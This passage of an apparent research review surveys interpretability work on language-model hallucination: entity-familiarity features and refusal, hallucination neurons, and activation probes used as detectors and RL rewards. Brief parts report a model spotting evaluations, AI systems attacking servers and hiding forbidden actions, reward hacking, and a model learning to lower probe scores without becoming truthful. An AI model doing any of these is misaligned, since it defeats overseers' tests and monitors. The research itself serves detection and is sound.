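The Dallas experiment suggests that an answer can be called reasoned only if the graph contains an intermediate feature for something the question requires but does not state, and the relevant words in the prompt activate that feature. Even that isn't enough, because mentioning Dallas would probably activate "Texas" features by association in almost any sentence, and the model could still be getting "Austin" from the shortcut.

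A wrong answer after a feature is suppressed is fairly weak evidence of reasoning, because many kinds of damage can spoil an answer. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is a stronger test because it should produce one specific answer, Sacramento, out of thousands of possible words. The case that the model reasoned its way to an answer is much stronger if several such replacements each produce the result that the rule requires.

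Claude 3.5 Haiku's mechanism for mental arithmetic partly meets this standard. Ameisen and colleagues found that when the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9 while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers can manipulate the two routes separately, but their description of them isn't yet accurate enough to predict every result.

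It also matters how much the answer depends on the intermediate step. Suppose the route through "Texas" carried a tenth of the influence on "Austin" and the direct route from "Dallas" carried most of the rest. The model would be doing some two-step reasoning, but the answer would mainly be a memorized association. A graph can be used to roughly estimate each route's share of the influence, as long as the error terms are small.

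To answer from memory, a model needs only a path from the subject to the fact, with no intermediate step. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model contained two main paths. One led from Jordan's name to basketball. The other led from the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and raised the probability of football as well as basketball. If the model named a sport for an unknown athlete and only the general path was active, the answer would look like a guess.

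However, a missing path is much weaker evidence than a path that researchers have found and tested. In the question about 1945, the model recognized the right year, but the graph showed no sign of it. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues say that if a safety check using their method finds no problem in a model, that is only modest evidence that there is none, because the method could easily have missed something. The method is therefore better at confirming that an answer is grounded than at proving that one is made up, which is what a hallucination detector has to do.

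An answer can also be false even when the graph correctly shows the steps the model took to reach it. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and someone asks it for the capital of the country containing Perth. The graph could run cleanly from Perth to Australia to Sydney, and replacing "Australia" with "France" could change the answer to Paris, as it should.

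## Hallucination as a failed check for known names

Tracing has also produced the best-known account of why a model makes things up. Lindsey and colleagues argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions by default, and that features for familiar names and topics switch this refusal off. The model makes up an answer when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has not stored the fact the user wants.

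### A refusal that is on by default

The main evidence comes from comparing a famous athlete with a name the model does not know. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like this nearly always end with a sport, so pretraining rewards a guess. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Later training had taught it not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

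In the attribution graph for the apology, sports features pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly to begin with "I apologize". Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation directly activate the "can't answer" group, so Lindsey and colleagues regard refusal as the default. A group of "unknown name" features strengthens the push to apologize. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a generic feature for first names helps activate them.

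When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

The researchers then boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing these features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model refuse, although the account predicts that it would. Most of the interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues infer from this that they found only part of the mechanism.

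In the researchers' example of a fabrication that arose without any intervention, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

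None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson, and turning them on made the model invent a paper. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model was therefore able to refuse in the Karpathy case, but recognizing the name prevented it from doing so. This is good evidence about that answer, but it is only one naturally occurring case in one model.

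### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features more systematically. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between. These labels are rough, because a model can guess a fact correctly or know a name but not the few facts tested.

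The researchers then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75 (0.80 minus 0.05). For an "unknown" feature, the known share is subtracted from the unknown share. To find general features, the researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types and chose the one that ranked highest. A feature that worked perfectly for players but failed on songs would not be chosen. The most general features appeared in the middle layers.

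The best pair of features in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, reacted to small changes in a name. The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These examples might only show that the features detect odd wording, so the researchers also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these too.

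To test the effect on refusals, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They added a feature's direction to the residual stream from the last token of the name to the end of the user's turn. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question, whatever the type of name. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Preventing every part of the network from writing in the "unknown" direction made refusals much rarer. The effects were similar but weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

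The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before any chat training, yet those features changed how often the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that pretraining builds the check for known names and chat training connects it to refusal. This would also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses "Pickleball" outside a conversation.

The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather a name's parts into its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to a known name, the heads paid less attention to that name, and the "known" direction had the opposite effect. This is probably because changing the stream at the name also changes the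 name's key. If the model still answers, it has less information about the name.

### Whether the model uses these features

Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the residual stream. Steering that strongly shows what a feature can do, but the feature may do little at its normal values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two features. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. The original steering method also worked again, raising the share of unknown-name questions the model declined from 33% to 79%.

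They then set the "unknown" feature to a high value within its normal range, only at the name's last token. Refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Raising the feature at that token to the extreme value that steering reaches added 12 points.

A second test paired each question about a known name with one about an unknown name. Gemma 2 2B declined the unknown questions 27.7 points more often. Che and Li copied the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one ("installing") and measured how much of this gap appeared. They also copied the value from the known question into the unknown one ("removing") and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They repeated both steps in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B with a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names.

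| | Gap produced by installing | Gap eliminated by removing |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| "Known" feature, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Broad direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Broad direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two published features has any effect that differs reliably from zero. The broad direction does better, but not consistently. In Llama, installing it is almost enough to produce the refusals, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

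Che and Li also asked the model about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the "known" feature recovered none. The information that helps the model recall facts is evidently present at the name's token, but not in that feature. These results are stronger evidence against a single switch than against the idea that the model checks names at all.

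### Models that recognize a name but never refuse

This account assumes that a model refuses to answer by default unless it recognizes the name, but some models almost never refuse. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to separate real Polish people and places from invented ones, using activations at the last token of the question. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 in the largest model from each of four families. Yet only one of these four models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, ever declined a question, while Qwen3-14B and the Polish models Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) similarly found two replies of "I don't know" in 2,520 answers from Bielik models.

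The pattern extends beyond Polish. On the factual question set PopQA, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recorded refusals on 62.9% of questions for a small Llama model and 1.7% for a small Qwen model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognized various names, and found that some models often declined while others always produced a confident biography. Name recognition therefore seems to be common, but whether refusal is connected to it depends on how developers trained the model.

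In Gemma-4-12B, where the connection exists, Brzezinka could both raise and lower refusals by steering the activations. The experiment used 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals about the other two groups from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and often made the text nonsensical. This extends the Gemma 2 result to a newer and larger model, but it has the weakness that Che and Li identified. Brzezinka applied the push at every token of the answer and acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal affects its refusals.

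Familiarity wasn't the only influence on those refusals either. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a different picture of the default. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions that have no definite answer or whose supporting text lacks the answer. Just before each model began to write, they calculated a margin:

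margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The researchers then divided the margin into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward layer. Whether a model answered or abstained, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of its layers. Contributions towards abstaining came later and were often too weak, leaving an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions with a positive margin.

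In these models, answering seems to be the default and abstention a late correction, roughly the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues describe. Both findings may be right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had its own chat training, and a question with a missing document is a different test from one with an unknown name. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the correction is hard to strengthen selectively. Moderately amplifying the parts that promote abstention cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%.

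### H-Neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for the source of hallucination in individual neurons rather than in features or directions. The researchers, at Tsinghua University, had six open-weight models answer trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. Another language model marked the words that contained the answer itself, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not blur the signal. They then measured each neuron's contribution at each token:

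contribution = size of what the neuron adds to the stream ÷ size of what its whole layer adds

They averaged this over the answer's tokens and trained a classifier to predict hallucination from the contributions of all neurons. The training penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The researchers called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons (0.01%) were H-Neurons.

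The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for four of the models, with the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in parentheses. The test sets contained equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
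| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

A few neurons carry a useful signal, although the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B did worse than guessing on invented things. Random neurons also did surprisingly well in some cases, which suggests that the signal is not confined to the selected neurons.

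Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that H-Neurons promote a general tendency to give users what they ask for, and that invented answers are one result. They also found that simply turning the neurons down was not enough to control hallucination. The classifiers worked on the base models too, so the pattern dates from pretraining, as Ferrando and colleagues found for the check on names.

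### Why the chosen neurons keep changing

Researchers who repeat the search for H-Neurons mostly don't find the same ones, which counts against the idea that hallucination arises in them. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, ran an adapted version of the search on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. The selected neurons could again be used to detect hallucination, and only nine were needed to reach an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia. But when the team repeated the selection on resampled training data, any two selections shared on average only 45–69% of their combined neurons. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar result, with only 4 of the 20 most useful neurons shared across five splits of the data.

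The selection method explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation. A classifier that gives one a weight of 2 and the other 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1. The penalty on absolute weights is 2 in both cases, so small variations in the data determine which neuron is selected. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with at least one neuron the method had not selected. When they penalized squared weights instead, which favours spreading weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked near the top.

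Two other studies also found that many neurons carry the signal. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), large enough sets of randomly drawn neurons did about as well as selected ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that, for medical questions, careful selection helped mainly with sets of fewer than about 50 neurons.

The selected neurons may also depend on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-Neuron classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. AUROC averaged 0.78 on the task each classifier was trained on and 0.56 on the others. However, their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting flaws in code, where a wrong answer has little in common with an invented fact. Classifiers transfer better between more similar tasks. The trivia classifier of Cavus and colleagues reached 0.87 on biomedical questions.

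None of this rules out a small group of neurons that cause hallucinations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* points out that many other neurons could reflect the activity of such a group and still be useful for detection. But the evidence for a causal group is modest. When Cavus and colleagues switched off their nine neurons, the share of correct trivia answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small change and in the wrong direction for reducing hallucination. Some of the drop may be extra refusals, which their labeling rule counts as errors.

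### Which errors the account explains

A failed check for known names best explains invented facts about obscure people and things. The model may recognize a name without having the relevant fact, or it may register that the name is unfamiliar but never have learned to decline. The first case may be common, because recognizing a name is a poor guide to knowing facts about it. Bielik models of every size distinguished well-known athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the smallest gave reliable facts for none of 42 well-known athletes and the largest for 19.

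The account explains much less about errors on famous subjects. A familiar name rightly switches off the refusal, but the model then retrieves the wrong fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) attributes such errors in questions about scientists to learned links with particular institutions, awards or fields. Fame alone doesn't explain them, since the paper found that models chose a wrong candidate less often when that candidate was the more famous one.

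A separate signal might catch some of these errors. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had answered, and found a feature that separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

This account does not cover errors of reasoning. A model that miscounts the letters in "DEEPSEEK" may still recognize the name, so familiarity does not show whether the count is right. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study, which leaves out most mistakes in arithmetic and logic.

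## The view that a readable warning signal is enough

The classifiers in the H-Neuron studies detected many hallucinations even though repeated searches selected different neurons. This inconsistency is a problem for locating where hallucinations begin, but it matters much less for warning users about doubtful answers, because many different sets of neurons support a useful warning.

Many researchers now care mainly about whether a signal in a model's activations predicts errors. They consider such a signal useful even if no one can explain the circuit behind it. One reason is that tracing an answer takes a practiced researcher one to two hours and gives a satisfying account for about one prompt in four. Probes are much faster. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed several probes on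 answers that took an open-weight model about 4.3 seconds each to write, and even the slowest probe needed less than 7 milliseconds per answer.

A probe also doesn't depend on a theory of how each error arises. A failed check for known names can explain why a model invents facts about obscure people, but not why it gets facts about famous people wrong. A probe trained on labeled examples of both errors might catch both. Researchers can test this with just a fresh batch of checked answers, but it is much harder to find out whether an attribution graph has left out an important step.

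### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites disappointing progress in this work, including the team's own. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long written reasoning and many actions in complex environments. The team also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years.

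The team's work on sparse autoencoders is an example of the slow progress it describes. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but it had no way to tell how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a probe built on a few readable autoencoder features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

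Autoencoders were still good at finding features nobody had thought to look for, such as those for known and unknown names. But Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset of examples. Researchers studying hallucination are in this position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a similar pattern for single neurons. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

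Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first and judging them by a "proxy task", a measurable test that stands in for the real goal. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction for this awareness in the model's activations. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers were able to repair the test even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

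The DeepMind team regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It doesn't want this work to stop, but thinks people should judge it by its results on practical tasks.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had changed direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, and that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

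Anthropic's reasons only partly support the pragmatic view. Monitoring may need only a reliable warning, but an investigator asking why a model attacked a server wants to know the cause. Hallucination is an easier case because a user who sees a warning next to a date can look the date up without knowing how the model produced it.

The approach also extends beyond hallucination. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking is when a model cheats at a task to earn a high score.

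### Building a probe

Researchers need labeled answers to build a probe for hallucination. Salehmohamed and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer about 15,000 questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. A second language model then judged whether the passage fully supported each answer. A program also labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. It counted an answer as grounded if the answer contained a reference answer or was close to one in meaning. If the passage did not answer the question, the program counted the response as grounded only if the model declined to answer.

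The labels determine what the probe learns to detect, which in this case is answers that the passage does not support. If the passage contains a false statement and the model repeats it, the answer counts as grounded.

The researchers also save the model's activations as it writes. Llama 2 7B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. Salehmohamed and colleagues stored activations for up to 96 tokens per answer, which is up to 12.6 million numbers, or about 25 megabytes. Many probes use only the 4,096 numbers for one token at one layer.

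The simplest way to fit a probe is to compare averages. Let μ₀ be the average activation for grounded answers and μ₁ the average for hallucinated ones. The difference between them is a direction:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe then scores a new activation h:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. The simplest choice is w = δ and b = 0.

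Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 2) for grounded answers and (3, 1) for hallucinated ones. Then δ = (2, −1), so the probe doubles the first activation and subtracts the second.

| | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average grounded answer | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Average hallucinated answer | (3, 1) | 5 |
| New answer | (2.5, 1) | 4 |

The midpoint between the two averages is 2.5. If the researchers use it as the threshold, the probe flags the new answer, which scores 4. A company that worries more about false alarms than missed errors could raise the threshold to 4.5, and the probe would not flag this answer. Setting b to −2.5 would lower every score by 2.5 and move the midpoint to zero.

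Researchers often use logistic regression instead, which chooses w and b by looking at every example. It turns each score into a probability of hallucination, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a grounded one. The first term is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand training examples can easily fit coincidences in the data.

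Researchers don't know in advance which layer has the clearest signal, so they compare layers by cross-validation. They might divide the training answers into five parts, fit a probe for each layer on four parts, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. They choose the layer with the best average score, then test the finished probe on held-out answers that weren't used to fit the weights or choose the layer. If they chose the layer by its score on the held-out answers, that score would be too high an estimate of how well the probe works on new ones.

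### How simple the signal is

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* showed that a probe can use a model's hidden states to predict whether its output is likely to be false. The title overstates the evidence, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model knows anything or means to deceive. In later work cited in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated in a few informative tokens. They also found that detectors trained on one dataset did not work on others without further training.

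Many later detectors were more complicated, and some tracked how activations change from layer to layer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, by Jungseob Lee, Jaehyung Seo and Heuiseok Lim, tests whether the added complexity helps. The researchers used three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their datasets were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two collections of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the models prepared answers, some factual and some hallucinated, instead of having them write their own, and recorded the activations at the last token.

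The table shows the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| What the probe uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All activations, with L2 regularization | 0.952 |
| All activations, without regularization | 0.928 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

The direction δ accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the activations, but on its own it provides 78% of the unregularized probe's advantage over guessing.

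The other directions are useless without δ, but combining them with δ in a probe raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 because they help cancel noise. Suppose one activation is higher by 1 for hallucinations, but also varies by up to 3 in either direction with the topic of the question. A second activation varies with the topic by the same amount, but isn't affected by hallucination. The second activation can't detect hallucinations by itself, but subtracting it from the first removes the effect of the topic and leaves a signal that identifies hallucinations perfectly.

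A standard formula makes this correction for all the activations at once:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Σ is a table of how the activations vary together among answers of the same kind. With about 4,000 activations, Σ has millions of entries, which are hard to estimate from a few thousand examples. Lee and colleagues used a method designed for this problem and reached an AUROC of 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ alone and the best probe.

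The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence for a simple signal than it seems. Removing δ gives the grounded and hallucinated answers identical averages, and logistic regression fitted to two groups with identical averages sets all its weights to zero. Its score would therefore have dropped to chance even if the two groups still differed in some more complicated way. Better evidence is that a small neural network, which could have used such differences, scored within 0.002 of the logistic regression in every case. None of the 12 more elaborate designs the researchers tried did better.

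Simple probes also did far better than methods that need no training. The average AUROC was 0.660 for a method in which the model rates whether an answer is true, and 0.529 for one that measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The choice of layer mattered less. A probe on the middle layer reached 0.941, and averaging probes from the five best layers reached 0.954. In an extended test of 25 models, the AUROC rose with model size, from 0.86–0.91 for the smallest models to nearly 0.98 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

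Lee and colleagues considered whether δ might reflect something superficial, such as answer length. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, so it explains little of the result. They also changed δ in the Qwen model as it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Strengthening δ made the model's choices less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful. This is some evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior, although it comes from one model and one dataset.

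The main limitation is that all these AUROCs come from prepared answers. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples to test whether δ also worked on text generated by a Qwen model. The best probe for prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the δ from prepared answers had an AUROC of only 0.477 on generated ones, no better than guessing. The δ for generated answers pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.095, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even across the three datasets of prepared answers, the directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

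The pilot shows that the 0.952 score is a poor guide to how a probe would perform in a chatbot, and that a company would need labeled examples from its own setting. Lee and colleagues say that a modest number is enough. The pilot doesn't show that probes fail on generated text, because a probe trained on generated answers might do well. The way researchers build their datasets may also inflate probe scores.

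### Catching inventions as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers that models had written. A page of legal or medical text can contain dozens of correct details and a few invented ones, so a single score for the whole page is not much help. The researchers instead scored every token. They concentrated on entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries and a probe can flag it as soon as it appears, whereas a claim usually isn't complete until the end of the sentence.

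The researchers started with 2,280 existing prompts that ask for facts and added about ten times as many of their own, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of landmark court cases. Each prompt also told the model to give as many specific details as possible, which encourages it to make some up. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked them up and labeled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

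The probe is the same kind of weighted sum as before, but the researchers apply it to each token's activations hᵢ:

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

The function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression. The activations come from a layer about 95% of the way through the network.

The labels cover whole phrases, which creates a difficulty for training. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the final token, "02", may be wrong. If the probe had to give every token in the phrase a high score, it would learn to flag harmless words such as "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

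loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss on the highest pᵢ in each phrase)

The second loss is low if at least one token in a hallucinated phrase gets a high score and every token in a supported phrase gets a low one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe starts by learning from every token and gradually concentrates on the most informative token in each phrase. In use, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

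On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. Semantic entropy is a method that samples several answers from the model, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If the model gives seven different dates in ten attempts at someone's birthday, the entropy is high and the answer is suspect. This method takes much more computation than the probe, which runs as the model writes and adds almost no delay.

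Obeso and colleagues improved the AUROC to 0.90 by also training LoRA adapters, which are small adjustments to the model's weights. These adapters can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to keep its behaviour close to the original. The plain probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't change what the model writes.

These results are more relevant to real use than those for prepared answers, but the labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels 84% of the time. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 20 out of 100 entities in an answer were false, the system would correctly label about 16 as hallucinations and wrongly label about 13 others.

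Random labeling errors would make the probe look worse than it is, but some of the errors are probably not random. Claude is more likely to find insufficient information about an obscure person than a famous one, and an "insufficient information" label counts as a hallucination even if the person is real. A probe could therefore score higher by detecting obscurity.

Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, though training on short answers was not enough for long ones. The probes detected incorrect answers to math problems, even though their training labels covered only entities. A probe trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by other models. A company can therefore save money by reusing the expensive labels, but this result also raises doubts about what the signal represents. A model reading another model's text did not make up the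 claims in it, so the probe may partly be detecting the kinds of statement that tend to be false.

Simple probes may not be the best choice for detecting hallucinations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes detect hallucinated tokens much better than linear ones. Lee and colleagues attribute a similar result to the difference between scoring tokens in free text and scoring whole prepared answers. Salehmohamed and colleagues also got their best results from more complex probes, which were small transformers. But their simplest probe averaged the activations over every layer and token, which could easily blur a signal concentrated in a few of them, so their comparison did not test the best simple probe.

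A warning is useful only if someone or something acts on it. As a proof of concept, Obeso and colleagues built a system that stops and declines to answer when the probe's score gets too high. A chatbot could also respond to a high score by searching the web or highlighting the doubtful phrase for the user.

### Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe

A developer can also use a probe's scores to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding accuracy in long answers takes a lot of work because it requires checking each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this checking with probes.

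The Goodfire researchers worked with Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 prompts from the collection that Obeso and colleagues had built. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model gets a separate prompt with the choice to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction properly fixes the problem. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web. Once trained, the probes cost about a ninetieth as much per rewarded response as Gemini's grading.

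With the full system running, the model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. That figure includes an extra step that takes a lot of compute, in which the model writes 32 possible responses to each alarm and the probes select the best. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less to begin with | 10 |
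| Corrections placed in the answer reduce later hallucinations | 35 |
| Corrections fix the claims the probe flagged | 13 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31% when it ran with the same monitoring and put its corrections into the text. This is good evidence that a warning signal can improve answers, but much weaker evidence that training on the signal makes a model more truthful by itself.

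One objection is that a model rewarded for low probe scores may learn to lower them without becoming more truthful. In the two-activation example, the probe's score is twice the first activation minus the second, and a score above 2.5 raises an alarm. If training lowered the first activation by 2 for every answer, every score would fall by 4. The average score for hallucinations would drop from 5 to 1, too low to raise the alarm, even if the model wrote the same false statements as before.

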